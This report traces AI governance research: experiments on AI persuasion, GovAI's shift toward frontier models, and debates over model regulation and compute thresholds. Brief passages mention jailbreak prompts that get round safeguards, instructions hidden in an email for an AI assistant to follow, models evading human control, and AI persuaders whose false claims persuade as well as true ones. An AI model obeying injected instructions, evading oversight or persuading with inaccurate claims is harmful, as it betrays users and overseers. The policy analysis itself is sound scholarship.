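*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, illustrates how the subject has split. It classes "epistemic erosion", in which AI-generated content makes it harder to tell truth from fiction, as a systemic risk, meaning a harm that emerges from AI's integration into society and that no single actor intended. It classes large disinformation campaigns as misuse and persuasion as a dangerous capability. Persuasion is the easiest of the three to test, because a researcher needs only a model and some people willing to talk to it.

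The wider research on epistemic security continued among people working on media and emergency planning. In a discussion paper, Demos (2025) calls for clearer responsibility within government, new regulation, support for domestic media and better protection of elections. Seger (2026) identifies seven areas for intervention in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, the full report on the September workshops. They include local news, media literacy and crisis protocols for online platforms, and only one is AI risk management. People working on frontier AI took just the part of epistemic security they could measure, so the concept as a whole never became a model test.

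### Debate champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by a team based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work. Before it, studies had found earlier AI systems about as persuasive as people on average. More recent experiments had found that chatbots could shift voters' preferences, talk people into and out of conspiracy beliefs, and perhaps match or beat online crowd workers. Nobody had established how chatbots compared with skilled persuaders who had good reason to try hard.

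The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. A program then assigned them at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a non-political chat with an AI. They weren't told whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, after which participants rated the position again. The persuasive effect is the extra shift in ratings compared with the non-political chat.

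| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift over neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 paid hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 |

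The AI models achieved about 13 to 14 points and beat every group. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This cut the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, with the debaters compared each time to the AI in the same experiment, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

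Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. It is plausible that the AI's lead came from making more claims, but this is not proven, because the correlation rests on only 13 points and the slowdown changed length and speed together.

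It also means that the AI's advantage depends on its setting as well as on the model. A messaging platform might remove most of that advantage by limiting the length and speed of automated replies. The chatbot would still be as persuasive as a coached debate champion and could hold any number of conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The donations were real but very small. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

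The effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their attitudes, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

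### What one conversation leaves out

Such a test is a good measure of how far one conversation moves the opinion of a paid volunteer. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation with the share of false claims (r = 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so developers can clearly affect this part of epistemic security.

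But the test leaves out how many people a campaign reaches. Suppose there are ten million voters. A chatbot that shifts its users' opinions by 13 points but has only 100,000 users moves the average by 0.13 points. An advertisement that shifts viewers' opinions by one point and reaches five million people moves it by 0.5. A developer could measure the 13-point shift before releasing a model, but the number of users depends on platforms, budgets and habits.

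It also leaves out what happens when several groups use the same tools. If rival parties deploy equally persuasive chatbots, their effects on opinion may roughly cancel out. But neither party can safely stop, and voters receive dozens of claims per conversation that they can't reliably check. They might respond by trusting nobody, including the health authority in the next pandemic. Newspapers might also lose readers to chatbots and cut the reporters who check claims. An experiment that measures changes in opinion would show little or no effect from the rival chatbots, and it would not measure the damage to newspapers at all. Both scenarios are still speculative, and testing them would require following whole populations and media markets for years.

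### Are the fears overblown?

There is a good case that AI persuasion matters less than these results suggest, and much of the evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. They point out that the amount of exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that existing opinions and limited attention have always made lasting change hard at scale. Few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy, and platforms can require proof of identity. AI could also improve public knowledge if it replaces political advocacy that is already selective or misleading. The decay from 12.9 points to 1.9 is probably the strongest evidence, because a campaign needs changes in opinion to last until people vote.

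The replies are weaker but have some force. One conversation still produced a shift of 1.9 points after most of a year, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. Nobody in the study talked repeatedly with the same persuader about the same subject over months, so the follow-up can't show whether effects add up or wear off each time. People might learn to discount arguments from AI, but labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far reduced their effect.

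A different reply, Seger's *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), accepts most of the sceptical case. Seger argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising, so a country could become less able to cope even if its citizens are no easier to fool than before. Her argument doesn't depend on the present situation being dire or on threats getting much worse. If she is right, even a persuasion test that found no effect would not be reassuring. It is hard to know where the threshold lies, however. Scenario workshops can show how a society might fall below it, but the participants write the scenarios, and a plausible story about a bank run gives little idea of how likely one is.

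## How did GovAI's research move from structural questions to frontier models?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that advises governments and AI companies and trains people to work for them. It dates its work from 2016 and developed within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Allan Dafoe as director. It left the university in 2021, and Effective Ventures sponsored it and ran much of its administration until 2024. GovAI listed the 2019 essay on structural risk among its output, and in 2023 several of its researchers helped write the best-known proposal for regulating frontier models. It publishes annual lists of its work, so outsiders can follow the change.

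### The early programme

In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) distinguished governance from AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how people build AI. He divided governance research into three clusters: the technical landscape (what kinds of AI may arrive and how fast), AI politics (how companies, governments, researchers and the public interact), and ideal governance (the institutions people would set up if they could choose).

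He named four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship very hard to remove.
- AI could lead great powers into a war, for example by giving whoever strikes first a large advantage.
- Developers could build superhuman systems that don't fully share human values.
- Competition could erode values, as each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately wants and what will keep it in the race.

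Dafoe's account already contained most of the structural idea. He described all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and thought building the right institutions was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them.

Most of Dafoe's questions were about politics, but the later focus on leading developers already appears in the scenario he used to show why the field was urgent. He imagined a leading laboratory that expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber operations or AI research within 6 to 24 months. He asked what advice anyone could give to the laboratory, to governments and to the public.

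### Three ways to picture advanced AI

Dafoe's 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute describes three perspectives on what advanced AI might be like. In the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is an AI agent far more capable than any human, perhaps after rapidly improving itself. In the ecology perspective, the world has many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's example is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine workers displace humans economically without a superintelligence taking over. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can change wages, the cost of surveillance and the balance of military power. Dafoe thought this perspective was closest to the view of most economists and policy analysts.

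He linked structural risk to the ecology perspective and especially to the general-purpose technology perspective. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, although it is hard to point to one person or group whose negligence or malice caused them.

Nuclear instability and the loss of epistemic security are two of the essay's five pathways to existential catastrophe. A third is a shift in power between countries. A state whose rival is growing stronger may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't credibly promise restraint later. A fourth combines inequality, job losses and authoritarian control, which could lock in bad values permanently. The last is value erosion, which Dafoe explained by generalising from the race to build AI. If developers compromise on safety when it reduces performance, then intense competition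 should also push people to give up any other value that reduces performance. He suggested privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples.

The essay also connects these perspectives to research priorities. The more someone fears a machine that gains a decisive advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement starting soon, "the more it makes sense to invest our attention on the cutting edge". That means finding the groups most likely to build a superintelligence and helping them develop a good culture, safety expertise and infrastructure. The more someone worries about the risks described by the other two perspectives, the more broadly they should work, and the more they need social scientists and policymakers.

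Two people can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about where to focus. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks nearly all of that risk comes from whichever laboratory first builds a superintelligence, so they should concentrate on a handful of laboratories. The other thinks it is spread over twenty scenarios of half a percent each, which leaves them no such target. Dafoe was too uncertain to choose between these views and recommended a broad portfolio.

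### What GovAI published in 2019 and 2020

According to its report for 2019, GovAI had a core team of seven researchers working on many subjects. The report summarised Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay as proposing "a third, perhaps more important, source of risk".

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) made the most developed structural proposal. It suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a meaningful share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous by historical standards. Its example threshold was annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, which would be $1 trillion if world output were $100 trillion.

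O'Keefe and colleagues were worried about an economy in which AI works well. If machines can replace most labour, many people may be unable to earn a living. A larger share of income would then go to the owners of capital, who are already relatively few. Digital industries also tend towards oligopoly, and a system that can apply what it learns in one field to another favours companies that already hold data from many fields. They stressed that economists disagree about all of this and that such a windfall is unlikely.

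Because the clause costs a company almost nothing until it has won, signing hardly slows it down beforehand, and competitors gain little by refusing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues instead used the low expected cost to argue that American company directors could lawfully agree to the clause. But the clause is voluntary and does nothing about how the money was made. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that it would be far from sufficient on its own and also supported public solutions.

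Other work looked at the balance between attack and defence. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that, in both, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because they can fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the same can't be assumed for AI research.

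Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe argued that export controls are at best a niche tool for technologies like AI, and a poor one unless governments use them carefully. Peter Cihon studied how international standards could help countries coordinate on AI research. GovAI's report for 2020 added work on antitrust and national security, on companies' patent strategies, and on what makes a technology strategically important to a state.

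### Frontier models become the main subject

By 2023 GovAI's emphasis had shifted to frontier models. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) highlighted a survey of experts on what leading AI companies should do to manage risk, a report on whether developers should openly release highly capable models, and the joint paper on frontier regulation. GovAI also put considerable effort into compute governance, which uses control over computing hardware as a policy tool. Its researchers proposed, for example, that companies renting out computing power be required to check who their customers are. Export controls, a niche tool in 2019, had become a regular subject of GovAI's advice to the American government.

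The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists risk management, compute governance and frontier regulation as GovAI's core research areas. New subjects included the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the main areas that year were risk management, threat modelling, American policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design and the governance of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Luca Righetti's report on bioterrorism is typical of the threat modelling. Companies test whether their models can help people make pathogens, but governments can't tell from a test score how many people might die. Righetti supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points,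 and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that this would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Reviewers reached similar medians, but with high uncertainty.

### Counting the papers

The table counts the main research publications in the five annual reports, excluding opinion pieces, short analyses, policy submissions and affiliates' separate work. GovAI sometimes listed the same paper twice, so the table counts each paper once, in the earliest of these reports to list it.

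A paper counts as structural if its main subject is AI's effect on work, wealth, markets, relations between states or society's ability to cope, or how states, companies or AI systems compete and coordinate. It counts as model-focused if its main subject is the testing, release, use or regulation of advanced AI systems, or their developers, or the computing power they need. Everything else is "other", including opinion surveys, hardware trends and general political science.

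| Period | Papers counted | Structural | Model-focused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 9 | 20 | 8 |
| Rest of 2024 | 22 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 2025 | 28 | 4 | 18 | 6 |

GovAI published six structural papers a year in both periods, with 12 in 2019 and 2020 and 18 from 2023 to 2025. Their share of the total fell from half to about a fifth because GovAI grew a great deal, and nearly all the growth in its publications was in work on models and their developers. Model-focused papers rose from one a year to 17 a year.

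The topics of the structural work also changed. In 2019 and 2020, much of it was about rivalry and who would control AI. Eight of the 18 papers from 2023 onward are about the economy, including jobs, market concentration and sharing AI's benefits between countries. Judging by titles, none of the papers in the five lists is mainly about nuclear weapons, so GovAI left that pathway to arms-control specialists from the start.

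The count relies on titles and short summaries, and another reader would sort some papers differently. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, counts as model-focused here, but it is also about competition, because it proposes that rival developers stop work together when a model fails a safety test. The same is true of a 2025 paper on companies that relax their safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model, and of one on shared infrastructure for AI agents. If all three counted as structural, the totals for 2023 to 2025 would be 21 structural and 48 model-focused, which is close to the original count. If papers that design agreements or international bodies didn't count as structural, the structural totals would be 9 for the early period and 13 for the later one.

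The count also treats every paper equally, whether GovAI staff wrote all of it or, as with the frontier regulation paper, were among 24 authors. Most importantly, it has no figures for 2021 and 2022, so it can't show whether the change came before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which matters a lot for explaining the change.

### Why did the work change?

Demand from governments was probably the main reason for the shift. In 2023 Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit, the United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. Garfinkel, by then GovAI's director, wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete proposals were scarce. GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the responsible department. A ministry that has to announce something within months can do more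 with a paper on testing or licensing models than with the observation that competition erodes values.

But GovAI also helped create the demand. Witnesses cited the frontier regulation paper in testimony to the US House and Senate. GovAI had prepared to meet that demand, too. In 2020 Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its answers, such as trained people, contacts and credibility. He thought any detailed plan written years in advance was almost certain to fail, but that experts who had tried to write one would be ready when leaders needed advice. On that view, researchers should shift to whatever questions decision-makers face, and GovAI's researchers largely did.

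Funders are another possible cause. By 2023, GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives large sums to reduce catastrophic risks, and it was about to cover most of GovAI's expenses for two years. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, the foundation focused on "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and avoided goals that might turn out to be harmful. In its example, a grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the grant is worth only 20.

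This way of thinking could count against structural proposals, because it is often hard to tell whether changing a market or a balance of power will help. But Open Philanthropy also gave tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe as an example of an uncertain goal, since it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. So in 2020 the foundation was not simply pushing for rules on advanced AI. Its idea of transformative AI didn't require superintelligence either, and its example of a possible disaster was an accidental nuclear war caused by automating command systems. It had funded Dafoe's work since 2017 and, along with OpenAI, helped fund the windfall clause report. Because the foundation funded both kinds of research, its funding alone can't explain the move from one to the other, although its priorities may have changed after 2020. GovAI's annual reports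 would be unlikely to contain evidence of pressure from donors.

Staff departures explain only part of the change. Two managers left GovAI for Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, its leading researcher on compute, went to RAND, but none of the three worked mainly on structural questions. Some early researchers who did work on them also left. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the windfall clause report, had moved to OpenAI by 2020, and Zwetsloot went to a think tank in Washington. But Garfinkel, who had worked on attack and defence and on the causes of war, stayed and became director. The people who arrived may matter more. GovAI's fellows often go on to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind or similar employers, and about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Young researchers who want those jobs have a good reason to study the problems those employers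 work on.

Dafoe went to work at DeepMind. In the 2020 essay he made two arguments that fit such a move, though he did not present them as reasons for it. He argued that leading developers deserve attention if superintelligence is the main danger, and that experts need trusted access to decision-makers. He illustrated the second point with the failed attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, which depended heavily on which advisers were involved. He already had ties to DeepMind, where six of his seven co-authors on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) worked. He remained on GovAI's advisory board until 2024, so GovAI had not lost contact with its founder when its research shifted.

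GovAI also kept working on structural questions. In 2023 it hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the effects of automation on jobs, because it expected the subject to become more important. In 2024 Manning and Saffron Huang looked "beyond the windfall clause" in an article on ways to spread AI's wealth before it becomes concentrated. The same year, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They wanted society to get better at avoiding, resisting and recovering from harmful uses of AI, such as election interference. GovAI planned to expand its work in 2026 to cover this kind of resilience and governments' own use of AI, including military use.

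## Why did the individual model become the unit of regulation?

Until 2023, most existing and proposed rules on AI applied to its uses. Governments planned to be strict about AI in policing or critical infrastructure, and the British government had announced that it would regulate AI according to context, because it thought the risks depended mainly on where people use the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that such rules would leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed, and that governments should regulate the most capable models directly. Its 24 authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks.

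### The argument for frontier regulation

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues call it a frontier model if it is highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed duties apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and they didn't think any model released by mid-2023 had such abilities. They left out narrow systems, such as one built to design toxic molecules, because the developers of these systems know what they are for and are easier to hold liable.

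They gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own:

- Developers can't fully predict or detect what a model will be able to do (the unexpected capabilities problem).
- Developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm (the deployment safety problem).
- A model's capabilities spread quickly, including to people whom no regulator can reach (the proliferation problem).

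Language models had improved smoothly on average as they grew larger, but some skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers dispute this. Users kept finding new abilities after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step. They had also repeatedly found prompts that got around safeguards, and an attacker could hide instructions in an email for an AI assistant to follow.

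Proliferation depends on cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Stanford researchers then adapted it to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work suggested that such imitations don't match the models they copy.

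If these three problems are real, a regulator who supervises hospitals or police forces may never see the dangerous user. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight during development, at release and afterwards, and proposed three building blocks. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Regulators would learn who is building what through registration, reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would enforce the standards with penalties or, for the highest-risk work, by requiring a licence to release a model and perhaps to train one. They compared licensing a release to drug approval, and licensing development to permits for experimental aircraft. They thought licensing would probably be excessive for the models of 2023.

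The proposed standards start with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers choose a harmful behaviour and try many ways of getting the model to produce it. They must then compare the result with what people could do without the model, because instructions that anyone can already find add little danger. Developers would also test whether the model reliably does what its users intend, bring in outside experts, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly after release, for example every three months. The results would determine how developers could release the model.

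| Result of the assessment | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but a lot of uncertainty | An assistant that summarises biology research as well as a person | Careful monitoring and limits on sharing the model itself |
| Some severe risks and some safe uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens escape them | Safeguards such as identity checks on customers |
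| Severe risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

### Misuse or accident

Anderljung and colleagues limited their subject to severe harm "via misuse or accident", the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found too narrow in 2019. But several of them knew the structural argument well. The six lead authors included Jess Whittlestone, who had written the 2022 clarification of structural risk with Sam Clarke, and Cullen O'Keefe, who had led the work on the windfall clause. Another author, Shahar Avin, had co-written the Cambridge report on epistemic security, and Dafoe gave feedback on the paper.

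They also acknowledged that frontier regulation was one part of a "broader policy portfolio" and that regulators must keep studying how a model's capabilities interact "with wider systems of institutions and incentives". They listed structural dangers in their own scheme: licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, companies with all the expertise could capture the regulator, and governments could abuse their new powers.

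This looks like a division of labour, since the paper left structural questions to other policies without denying that they matter. But it gave governments a detailed scheme of tests, reports and licences for models, and only general advice about institutions and incentives. Listed authors didn't have to agree with everything in the paper, so we can't tell from the author list what each of them would have preferred.

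### Why models suit regulators

A regulator needs something it can identify. A model has a name, a release date and a company responsible for it, and officials can test it before its release. Competitive pressure and declining trust in the news have none of these features. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a legal definition that would tell a developer before training whether the rules applied. They suggested basing it on the inputs to training, since nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

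Training compute is the easiest input to count. For a language model, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. For every token in the training data, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the calculation to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

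Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", as the law defines it. The US executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

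A company can calculate how much compute a model's training will use before it buys any computing time. Anderljung and colleagues used 10²⁶ FLOP as their example of a threshold because estimates suggested that nobody had yet trained a model with that much. They added that a company able to pay for so much compute can also afford to comply with the rules. A compute threshold therefore spares small firms and universities, which makes it easier to pass into law.

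### The politics of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't mention models or propose a policy, but it probably helped make catastrophic AI risk a normal subject for governments.

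According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), Britain began with the context-based approach and shifted its focus to frontier AI in early 2023. In June the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had recruited a team with over 50 years of combined experience and that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it deep access to their models. Its first progress report argued that a neutral third party has to evaluate models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

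The Taskforce also brought in people with a broader view of risk. David Krueger, who thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, worked with it while it planned its research. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways of governing technology, joined on secondment to design "social evaluations for frontier models". Even this work on society took the form of model tests, as one would expect of a body set up to test models.

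Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, named two risks as the summit's focus: misuse, and loss of control over advanced systems that don't follow human intentions. The summit left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing international bodies and national policy. The government said it wasn't trying to minimise those risks and wanted to avoid duplicating other work. It also wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants.

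A week before the summit, the UK government published a much broader discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. It covers only highly capable general-purpose models and excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within that limit, it makes many of the familiar structural arguments, including that competition discourages spending on safety, that a few firms could control the market, and that news organisations could lose readers to AI answers. It also warns that people may hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking back control is very costly, "even without any intention by any AI developer for this to happen".

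Little of this appeared in the summit's conclusions. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agreed that serious risks could come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" and should test and evaluate their systems. According to the UK government's chair's summary, participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability particularly pressing. On the summit's last day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, joined ten companies in *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement on cooperating to test models.

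British officials therefore knew the structural arguments when they chose a narrower agenda. They probably chose it because rival governments and companies can agree to test models at a two-day meeting, but can't settle how to reduce competition among themselves. Critics suspected other motives. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that exempts existing models from attention. Others thought companies liked the term because it would postpone rules for products they were already selling. That criticism has some force for 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues thought no existing model qualified as a frontier model, but it weakened as new models crossed the thresholds.

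### Is safety a property of a model?

The strongest objection to regulating individual models came from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and where. A phishing email, for example, is usually an ordinary message asking someone to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model isn't shown, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

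Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They would still test models to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

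Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the mistake has lasted because it "would be convenient for everyone if it were true", which is not evidence that it is. Companies could then establish that a model was safe enough to release, researchers could apply the technical methods they already have, and courts could hold a developer liable only when its guarantees failed. Much the same features make models attractive to a regulator.

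Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it is weaker for accidents. It also depends on the model being given only a harmless part of a harmful plan. An AI agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake page and empties the account handles much more of the plan, so its developer can do more to stop it. Testing a model can also show whether it could do all of that. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply signed "Cullen" (probably O'Keefe), says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting. This position is sensible and closer to both sides than the titles suggest. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves written that the same copywriting skill helps a company's internal communications and a propagandist, and that the developer can't tell the two uses apart in advance.

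### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was one of the 24 authors of the 2023 proposal. In 2024 she published a critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also describes three ways in which a model can become more capable without using much more training compute:

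- Developers can let a finished model do more computation on each question, for example by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and keeping the best.
- They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation.
- They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said that it performed about as well as Meta's older 405-billion-parameter model. The new model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By that estimate it falls below the European threshold, while the older model's training compute was almost four times the threshold.

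Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. According to the British discussion paper, algorithmic improvements had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Anderljung and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested that the threshold could fall automatically as models improve on standard tests.

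California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Newsom wrote that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objections combine Hooker's arguments with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Several large developers had also opposed the bill, so it isn't clear how much those arguments influenced his decision.

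The main defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who had both worked at GovAI. They treat a threshold as an initial filter that selects the models regulators should examine more closely. They agree that compute thresholds are insufficient and call them "one tool among many". They think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds would be better, because regulators can use both. For the future, they suggest combining training compute with test results or the number of users, and they consider "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, especially promising.

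This answers much of the criticism. If crossing a threshold only leads to closer examination, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it loses some time and money. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets examined, and Hooker's evidence is mostly about such models. Heim and Koessler's filter therefore works only if regulators update it often, and lawmakers are usually slow to do that.

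### From models to companies

Regulators can avoid some of these problems by targeting the company instead of the model. Anderljung and colleagues had noted in a footnote that governments could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the idea in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposing rules triggered by features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover all of the company's work, including models it uses internally and never releases. A company couldn't escape them by splitting its compute among several smaller models, and a university with one large model would be less likely to fall under rules designed for the biggest developers.

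American states have since adopted a mixture of the two approaches. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after his veto. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk that covers their internal use of models. The law also requires reports on serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

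New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used a different measure of size, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same approach in SB 315.

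| Measure | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
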